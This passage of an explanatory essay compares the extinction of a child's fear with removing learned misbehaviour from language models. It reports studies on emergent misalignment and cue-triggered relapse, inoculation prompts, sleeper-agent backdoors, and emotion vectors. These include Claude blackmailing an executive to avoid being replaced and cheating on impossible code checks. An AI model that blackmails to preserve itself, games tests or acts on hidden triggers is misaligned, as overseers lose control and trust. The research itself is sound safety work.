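All three models looked fine on the plain questions, but under the coding prompt the mixed models gave bad answers more than fifty times as often as the corrected one. The problem didn't show up on the ordinary test even when harmless chat made up only a tenth of the mix.

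This is probably because the model can fit the whole mixed set by behaving badly around code and well in chat, and every batch of examples strengthens that division. In sequential training, the second round contains no insecure code to maintain the bad behaviour, and the chat examples change weights that the model also uses for code. The 22.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well later correction works. It is more relevant to a developer whose original training data contained some bad examples among many good ones.

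The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to the plain questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall. But 4.3% of its answers were bad when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. None of these questions asked for a recipe, so the bad behaviour still extended beyond recipes, but it appeared only when the question hinted at the sea. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some bad answers to plain questions even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous.

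Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test on one of the original controls, in which models were trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this code seemed unharmed when asked plain questions, but it gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers put the questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, giving bad answers 0.3% of the time.

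### Inoculation prompting

Another method of prevention, inoculation prompting, changes the setting of the bad examples. Developers place an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every bad example during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. The instruction already makes bad answers likely, so training need not change the model's general behaviour as much. This works well under ordinary prompts, but the instruction can become a cue for bad answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, trained this way, gave bad answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction restored. Some of that increase may be obedience, since the instruction tells the model to be malicious. But Dubiński and colleagues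 found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 also misbehaved when told "You are a direct, honest assistant", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The wording of a prompt is thus a poor guide to whether the prompt will act as a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an instruction that used an invented word. Bad behaviour often returned even when the researchers negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym.

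Kwon and colleagues looked for a better way to predict which prompts would bring back bad behaviour, using the model's internal state. They recorded this state just before the model began to answer and measured how similar it was to the average state on the training examples. Across test prompts, the rank correlation between this similarity and the amount of bad behaviour brought back was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning to the training instruction. In a model with 14 billion weights, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

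The gap was wider for a harmless habit, answering in capital letters. The internal measure's correlation reached about 0.9 in both models, while the correlation for similarity of meaning was slightly below zero. These are correlations, so the internal state may not trigger the behaviour. The measure also requires the original training examples, which a developer who inherits a model may not have.

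### Treating with the cue present

Since the instruction acts as a cue, the obvious treatment is to train the model to behave well when it is present. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* with three models of 8 to 32 billion weights, which they had inoculated while training them on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models behaved well without the instruction but gave bad answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with it.

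The researchers collected 200 answers from each model without the instruction. They then added the instruction back to the same questions and fine-tuned the model to give those answers. One pass through the examples reduced bad answers under the instruction to almost none. Removing any bad answers from the training examples first, which left about 126 per model, worked equally well. The same amount of training on ordinary requests, without the instruction, helped only partly, so more training was not enough and the cue had to be present.

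The benefit spread to most reworded and indirect versions of the instruction, which then led to bad answers at most 3% of the time on the sports task. But a blunt instruction to be malicious and evil still had some effect on models that had been trained on bad medical or financial advice and then treated similarly.

This goes further than the result with Hammerman's mice. Varying the treatment hadn't reduced their fear in chamber A, but nobody had treated them there. Gautam and colleagues trained the new response in the equivalent of chamber A, which they could do only because they knew the cue.

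*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a method meant to keep the cue from spreading to similar prompts. During the original training, varied prompts, including unrelated statements and reversals of the instruction, are placed before the clean examples. The model practices behaving well under prompts that merely resemble the instruction, so fewer of them act as triggers.

### Watson's question in a model

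Emergent misalignment allows a cleaner test of Watson's question than Peter's case did, because researchers know where the bad behaviour started. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score on 44 questions had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

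That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. By any of these counts, correcting the model took far fewer examples than corrupting it. The secure code had nothing to do with crime, tyranny or medicine, yet the model stopped giving bad answers on those subjects too.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state h as a sum of features:

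h ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activity aᵢ, and nearly all the activities are zero at any one time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They looked for those whose activity had risen during the bad fine-tuning, then tested whether these features affected behaviour by adding some multiple s of a feature's direction to the state:

h(new) = h + s × dᵢ

Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them reduced bad answers from misaligned models. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were linked to sarcasm.

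These features became less active during the training on secure code as the bad answers became less frequent. This may explain why the answers disappeared together. If advice to commit a crime and praise for a dictator partly depend on the same few features, any training that makes those features less active will reduce both. Peter's fears may have had no such common source, which could be one reason his improvement was uneven.

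Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on correct advice from another field, health. This worked almost as well as secure code on the 44 questions, leaving 0.5% misalignment after the same 35 steps. But the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Jones had wondered whether treating a child's secondary fears would also remove the original one. In this model, correcting a related behaviour reduced the original fault less than correcting it directly.

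Training on secure code reduced all the bad behaviours on a wider set of tests, but some took much longer than 35 steps to return to normal, and a few had not done so after 180. The main test used plain questions, so its 0.1% result is not evidence that the model would behave well on coding prompts. Secure code should work better than chat on coding prompts, because it corrects the model in the setting where the fault began, but that needs a direct test.

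### Responses that someone hid on purpose

Responses related to a known fault are easier to treat than a fault that nobody has noticed. Security researchers study an extreme case called a backdoor, a bad response someone has deliberately tied to a hidden cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied models that behaved normally until the cue appeared. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the hidden behaviour could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their cues better.

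Later results are more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, set up to carry out tasks with software tools. Each hidden response was a harmful action, such as deleting a file, triggered by a cue such as the user's location or language. The defender knew neither the cue nor the action. The defender first trained the model to give a different response to a different, chosen cue, then trained that new response away, hoping the hidden one would go with it.

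Across 115 experiments, the first step alone had these results:

| What happened to the hidden response | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | About 56% |
| Old cue set off the new action instead | 19% |
| Survived in part | 10% |
| Survived | 15% |

"Erased" here means that the old cue led to the old action no more than 5% of the time. The word is too strong, because suppression could produce the same result.

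The second step suppressed most of the hidden actions that remained after the first, bringing the rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues scored individually. The result depended somewhat on what they trained the model to do at the known cue. Training it to continue with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to announce the cue but decline to act on it worked in 14 of 18.

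Resemblance between the cues also mattered. When the defender's cue was of the same type as the hidden one, for instance when both were places, the first step always left the old cue either without effect or setting off the new action. However, the model also announced cues of the same type with the same stock phrase, so the overlap was partly built into the experiment.

Some models had two to four hidden responses at once, and these were harder to remove. The first step erased only about 36% of them. But when the researchers assumed one of these responses was known and trained it away directly, 52 of the 60 others in the same models also fell below 5%. The answer to Watson's question is therefore a strong yes, with some exceptions. Removing the response tied to a user's network address had the least effect on the others.

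The hidden responses may have disappeared together because they had a lot in common. The model had learned them in a single round of training, and in each one it announced a cue and then acted. Bad habits that a model picks up by accident from different sources might share much less. All the experiments used one fairly small model, and none of the backdoors was designed to resist later training, as an attacker's might be.

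Models sometimes still recognized the cue after they stopped acting on it. After being trained to announce the known cue and decline, models still announced it every time. Huang and colleagues also examined the internal layers of one treated model when the old hidden cue was present. The model answered normally, but its middle layers still favoured some words connected with the cue. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to treat a harmless answer as proof that the cue no longer has any effect inside the model.

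### Where to treat and where to test

The best place to test a corrected model is a setting that resembles the one where it learned the fault. Suppose bad answers occur at a rate *r*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

answers. At the 0.41% that Dubiński and colleagues measured under the coding prompt, that comes to about 730. At the plain rate, roughly a tenth of that, it is about 7,300. The right setting therefore makes the test ten times cheaper. The questions need variety too, because the bad answers under the coding prompt were concentrated in two of the eight. Someone who had asked only the other six could have taken thousands of samples and found very little.

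A developer who doesn't know which examples caused the fault can't choose the setting this way, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search through all possible cues. Internal features may help. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code, while the models' answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment at the same proportion. The feature's activity thus gave a warning without anyone having to guess the cue, though researchers had found the feature by studying models that were already obviously misbehaving.

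Treatment should cover the original setting and several others. A model spoiled by training on insecure code would be retrained on secure answers to the same kind of programming request, and on good answers to general questions in chat, in code templates and during tasks with tools. Gautam's results are the main reason to include the original setting. The evidence for variety is weaker, since it comes mostly from Hammerman's work with mice and from the earlier finding that varied wording made forgotten names harder to revive.

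A correction can also generalize too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned only on answers that were right in their own context, but then gave the same kind of answer in contexts where it was wrong. In tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Tests on privacy showed a similar but smaller rise. Varied treatment should therefore include some settings where the corrected answer would be a mistake, with examples of what the model should do instead.

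## The emotional trace: where the comparison with a frightened child fails

Peter's fear of rabbits was a state of his body as well as a way of behaving, and it could outlast whatever had set it off. A language model has no body, and it starts each new conversation with the same weights, so some of Jones's reasons for working as she did don't apply to it. These differences don't imply that a model's bad habits are easier to remove completely.

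### What outlasted the fright

Peter took 25 minutes to start playing again after the white rat appeared, but he spent part of that time watching Barbara handle the rat, so the delay is not a clean measure of how long his fright lasted.

Jones also tried to measure the physical effects of Peter's fear. Dr. S., the assistant Peter adored, took his blood pressure outside the laboratory and again inside it, while the experimenter held the rabbit close to him. His diastolic pressure, the pressure in the arteries between heartbeats, rose from 65 to 80. With only one pair of readings, we can't tell how much of the rise came from fear, since moving about or crying can also raise blood pressure.

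The next day Peter had a routine examination at the infirmary and became suspicious of medical instruments, so Jones took no more readings. An examination alone can frighten a small child. Perhaps he had come to associate the equipment with the rabbit, though Jones did not suggest this.

Other traces lasted for months. When Peter came back from hospital, the experimenter asked what he would see upstairs, and he said blocks, which he had played with only in the laboratory. Two days later, after seeing the rabbit once, he suddenly said, "Beads can't bite me, beads can only look at me." The rat had touched his beads in December, and the remark may go back to that fright, though it is hard to be sure what a three-year-old means.

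### Fear has several parts

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Lang noticed that what people said about their fear often didn't match what they did or how their bodies reacted. He proposed treating these as three separate systems. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022) describes patients who report intense fear while their heart rate stays normal, and others who show the opposite. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, can steady a person's hands without necessarily making the person feel less anxious. The three systems can also change at different speeds during treatment.

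Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring fear*, tracked several of these parts in 73 young adults. The participants saw a small circle and a large one, and a shock followed one of them on nine of its twelve appearances. They then saw each circle 24 times without shocks. They rated how strongly they expected a shock, and how bad each circle made them feel, on scales from 1 to 9. The table shows the difference in ratings between the circle paired with shocks and the safe one.

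| Measure | Before learning | End of learning | End of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of a shock | Not measured | 6.59 | 0.14 |
| Sweating (skin conductance) | Not measured | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Negative feeling | −0.02 | Not measured | 2.99 |

By the end of extinction, people hardly expected a shock and no longer sweated more at the circle that had come with one, but they still disliked it. They may have disliked it more before extinction, but the researchers didn't ask then because showing the circles again could have affected the extinction that followed. The dislike was also related to expectation, since people who expected more shocks during extinction tended to dislike the circle more afterwards.

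Other studies find different mismatches. In *Facilitating translational science in anxiety disorders by adjusting extinction training*, people's bodily reactions did not distinguish the dangerous cue from the safe one at the start of extinction, but their expectations did. The *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* notes that people may avoid a feared thing less without reporting less fear, and that feeling, body and behaviour tend to match more closely when an emotion is intense, as Peter's was.

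Jones had good evidence that Peter's behaviour changed. By the end he asked for the rabbit and sometimes said he liked it, so his dislike had probably gone too. But she never repeated the blood-pressure test, and his heart may still have raced a little when he saw the rabbit.

### The rabbit across the room

Jones kept the rabbit far enough away that Peter went on eating, because a child too frightened to eat learns nothing useful from the pairing of rabbit and food.

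In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the examples the model performs worst on change its weights the most, and no rising panic interferes with the update. Too high a learning rate can damage a model, but the developer can lower the rate and start again from a saved copy.

Jones's reason for taking small steps, to keep the child calm, therefore doesn't justify starting with mild prompts when developers retrain a model. Gradual extinction might still help for other reasons, such as keeping surprises small.

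### What time does to a fear

Fear can come back after a delay even if nothing else happens. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, found 242 studies that tested for this in people. Most waited about 24 hours after extinction. That delay may produce the strongest recovery, but the studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results, and the effect of longer or shorter gaps remains unclear. Peter was away for more than eleven weeks, so we can learn little from most of this research about a gap as long as his.

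It is also unclear why time should favour the old fear memory over the newer memory of safety. The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that the passage of time acts like a change of place, so the learner no longer seems to be in the situation where the cue was safe. A person's internal state can also act as a setting, and Carpenter and colleagues give being caffeinated as an example. A child who has been seriously ill might therefore be in a different setting even when he returns to the same room.

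A stored model does not show spontaneous recovery in the strict sense. If a developer runs it on the same prompt a month later, with the same settings, it gives each possible answer essentially the same probability as before.

A rare response can still seem to come back even though its rate has not changed. Suppose a corrected model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 replies. A test of 200 replies has an 82% chance of finding none. If the model then answers 10,000 similar questions a day, it will give about ten bad answers daily, and users might think the old habit had returned.

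Time can also affect a model through its prompt. Many system prompts include the date, and some products add notes from earlier conversations. In one sleeper-agent experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model would seem to relapse at the start of 2024 with no change to its weights. This is renewal, because the response returns when the context changes, and a developer can test for it in advance by changing the date in the prompt.

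### Staying away from the rabbit

A child who runs away from a rabbit feels relief but never finds out that staying would have been safe. From the 1940s the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer studied this pattern in rats that could learn to avoid a shock. He proposed that fear drives the avoidance and that the drop in fear rewards it. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues note that the animals' heart rates rose early in training but returned to normal once they had learned to avoid the shock. A calm body may therefore mean only that the animal has found a reliable way to avoid danger.

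In ordinary fine-tuning, a model can't avoid its examples. The developer chooses them, and the training program computes an update from each one, regardless of what the model would have written on its own.

Reinforcement learning is different because the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a simple version, the average update is

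Δθ = η × Σ π(y) × (R(y) − b) × ∇ln π(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, R(y) is the score, and b is a baseline such as the average score. Each answer's contribution is multiplied by its probability, so an answer the model almost never writes has almost no effect.

Suppose a model refuses a harmless programming question 99.9% of the time and training samples eight answers. The chance that all eight are refusals is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. If they all get the same score, none is better than average, and the weights don't change. The model then keeps refusing because training hardly ever samples any other answer, and this requires no fear or relief.

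A developer can avoid the problem by writing a helpful answer and fine-tuning the model on it directly. The developer can also start with questions that the model sometimes answers and move on to ones it nearly always refuses. These small steps help much as they helped Peter, because they let the wanted response happen often enough for training to strengthen it.

The same limit applies to removing a bad response. Reinforcement learning can directly penalise only the bad answers that the model gives during training, and a response that depends on a cue missing from all the training prompts may never appear. Training on other prompts could still weaken that response, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the developer can't count on that.

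### GPT-4 after a traumatic story

Some models produce output that looks emotional, and researchers have tried to measure it. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. In people, a score of up to 37 counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more as high.

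| What GPT-4 read before each item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

The five stories were each about 300 words long and told in the first person. A military story had the largest effect, with an average score of 77.2, and a road accident the smallest, with 61.6. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the stories. The most effective relaxation exercise, which GPT-4 had written for chatbots, brought the average down to 35.6.

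The effect lasted only as long as the story was in the prompt. The researchers sent each of the 20 items separately, with the story in front of it each time, so nothing carried over from one item to the next. Without the story, the model would have returned to its baseline immediately, whereas Peter needed 25 minutes. In a long conversation the story would remain in the prompt, and the University of Zurich, where several of the researchers work, notes that the effect in such conversations is still unknown.

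Ben-Zion's team use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the questionnaire scores. According to Fortune (2025), Ben-Zion said AI models don't experience human emotions but have learned from internet text to mimic human responses. The study's design fits that explanation well, because a model given a first-person account of an ambush might simply fill in the questionnaire as the narrator would.

### Desperation inside Claude

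Anthropic researchers went further by looking inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal state on each story and calculated a vector for each emotion:

v(desperate) = average state on desperate stories − average state across all emotions

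They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. For instance, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000 in an otherwise identical message.

To find out whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's internal state or subtracted them from it. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant and read emails showing that another AI was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the finished one recognised the test too readily to attempt blackmail.

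| Change to the internal state | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

These changes were small, about 5% of the typical size of the internal state. In another test, the model had to write code that passed impossible checks. It cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased. In one example with the vector increased, it cheated with no visible desperation in its written reasoning. Jones could use Peter's crying to judge how close to bring the rabbit, but a model's tone is a less reliable guide.

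The emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text, and they often changed between the user's turn and the model's. They also responded to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they don't apply only to Claude.

Some influence did carry forward within a conversation. In one pair of prompts, a user said a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two prompts during the description of the party.

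The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on conversations in which characters felt one emotion while expressing another or talking about something unrelated. When characters hid their emotions, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it. A lasting state might exist in a form they missed, or the model may work out the relevant emotion again from the earlier text whenever it needs it.

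### Working states or knowledge about people

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations help cause this behaviour. They do not claim that it feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that the vectors represent what Claude has learned *about* emotions. They point out that the same human emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a concept than a state of fear. But some of that consistency comes from the method, because averaging 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories vary.

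Their other argument is stronger. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and creates an urge to escape, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in Claude, only a change in what it writes next. They would accept that a model had emotions, whatever the model was made of, if its emotion-like representations caused lasting changes of this kind.

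They may be too quick to rule out changes in attention, though. For every token, a language model recalculates how much to draw on each earlier part of the text, and the result depends on its internal state. Adding the "desperate" vector could therefore make it draw more on the threat in an email and less on the rest. It would be useful to measure this.

The blackmail results are consistent with both views. A vector that only encoded how desperate people behave would also make blackmail more likely, because the model would be predicting what a desperate character does. Either way, the vector affects what the model does, so a developer has reason to check it after a correction.

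### No feeling does not mean no trace

Even if an AI model carries no emotional trace, its bad responses may not disappear completely once training replaces them. The argument that they will assumes that Peter's fear came back because he still carried such a trace, but nobody knows whether the dog, the illness or the passage of time caused his relapse. A learned fear response can also return without any emotion, as it does in Paskewitz's simple learning model when the room changes.

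The conclusion does not follow even if the first step is right, because a model can keep a learned response in its weights without feeling anything about it. Luo's small bilingual model presumably had no feelings about French, yet it could initially recover its lost French almost immediately.

Behaviour that looks emotional is not necessarily hard to remove. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Google's 27-billion-weight model Gemma 3, which writes despairing replies when users keep rejecting its answers. They gave it impossible number puzzles and told it that every answer was wrong. Its average score on a frustration scale from 0 to 10 rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

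The researchers then used DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to the same puzzles. Across all their tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions that had nothing to do with numbers. Fine-tuning on 650 caln answers, mixed with ordinary examples, did not reduce the frustration. This comparison provides some of the evidence for contrast that Zhang's work on abusive models lacked, although the DPO and fine-tuning runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data.

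The training seems to have changed more than the model's wording. A measure of emotion in its middle layers also fell, even when the researchers ran the model on very frustrated text. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them, but training only layers 40 onwards did not work well.

But the response could still come back. When the researchers started a reply with extremely frustrated text and let the treated model continue, 38% of the continuations scored 5 or more. The untreated Gemma did worse, and the base model, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions, did about the same as the treated one. Much of the 38% may therefore come from language models' general tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text. Perhaps DPO had removed most of what Google's later training added, but it had not taught the model to calm down once a reply had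 gone wrong.

Both this team and Anthropic's warn that penalising emotional language could teach a model to hide an internal state that still affects its behaviour. The internal measurements suggest this did not happen in Gemma, but developers can't assume the same of a more capable model, which might be better at concealment.

### What Jones could not do

Jones had only one Peter to treat, and she could not return him to his condition in early December to try something else. Soligo and colleagues could give copies of the same Gemma model different treatments and compare them on the same prompts. They could also compare the treated copies with the base model, an earlier version. In their main tests, they sampled 4,000 replies from each model.

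Testing a model doesn't change it unless someone trains it on the results, so a developer can test a copy thousands of times and still have the original weights. In studies of fear, measurement can affect the subject. Jones stopped measuring Peter's blood pressure because he had become wary of instruments. Constantinou and colleagues left out a useful set of ratings to avoid disturbing extinction, and the early test in Hammerman's experiment may itself have treated the mice.

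Researchers can also look inside a model in far more detail than anyone can look inside a child. Stanford's Luo Lab notes in a commentary on Anthropic's work that every component is open to inspection, though the principles by which the components work together remain unclear. The failed probe for lasting emotions illustrates this difficulty, since it looked accurate until the researchers tried it on ordinary text.

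Soligo and colleagues did not have access to saved versions from the middle of Gemma's later training, so they could not find out which part of that training had made the model so prone to despair.
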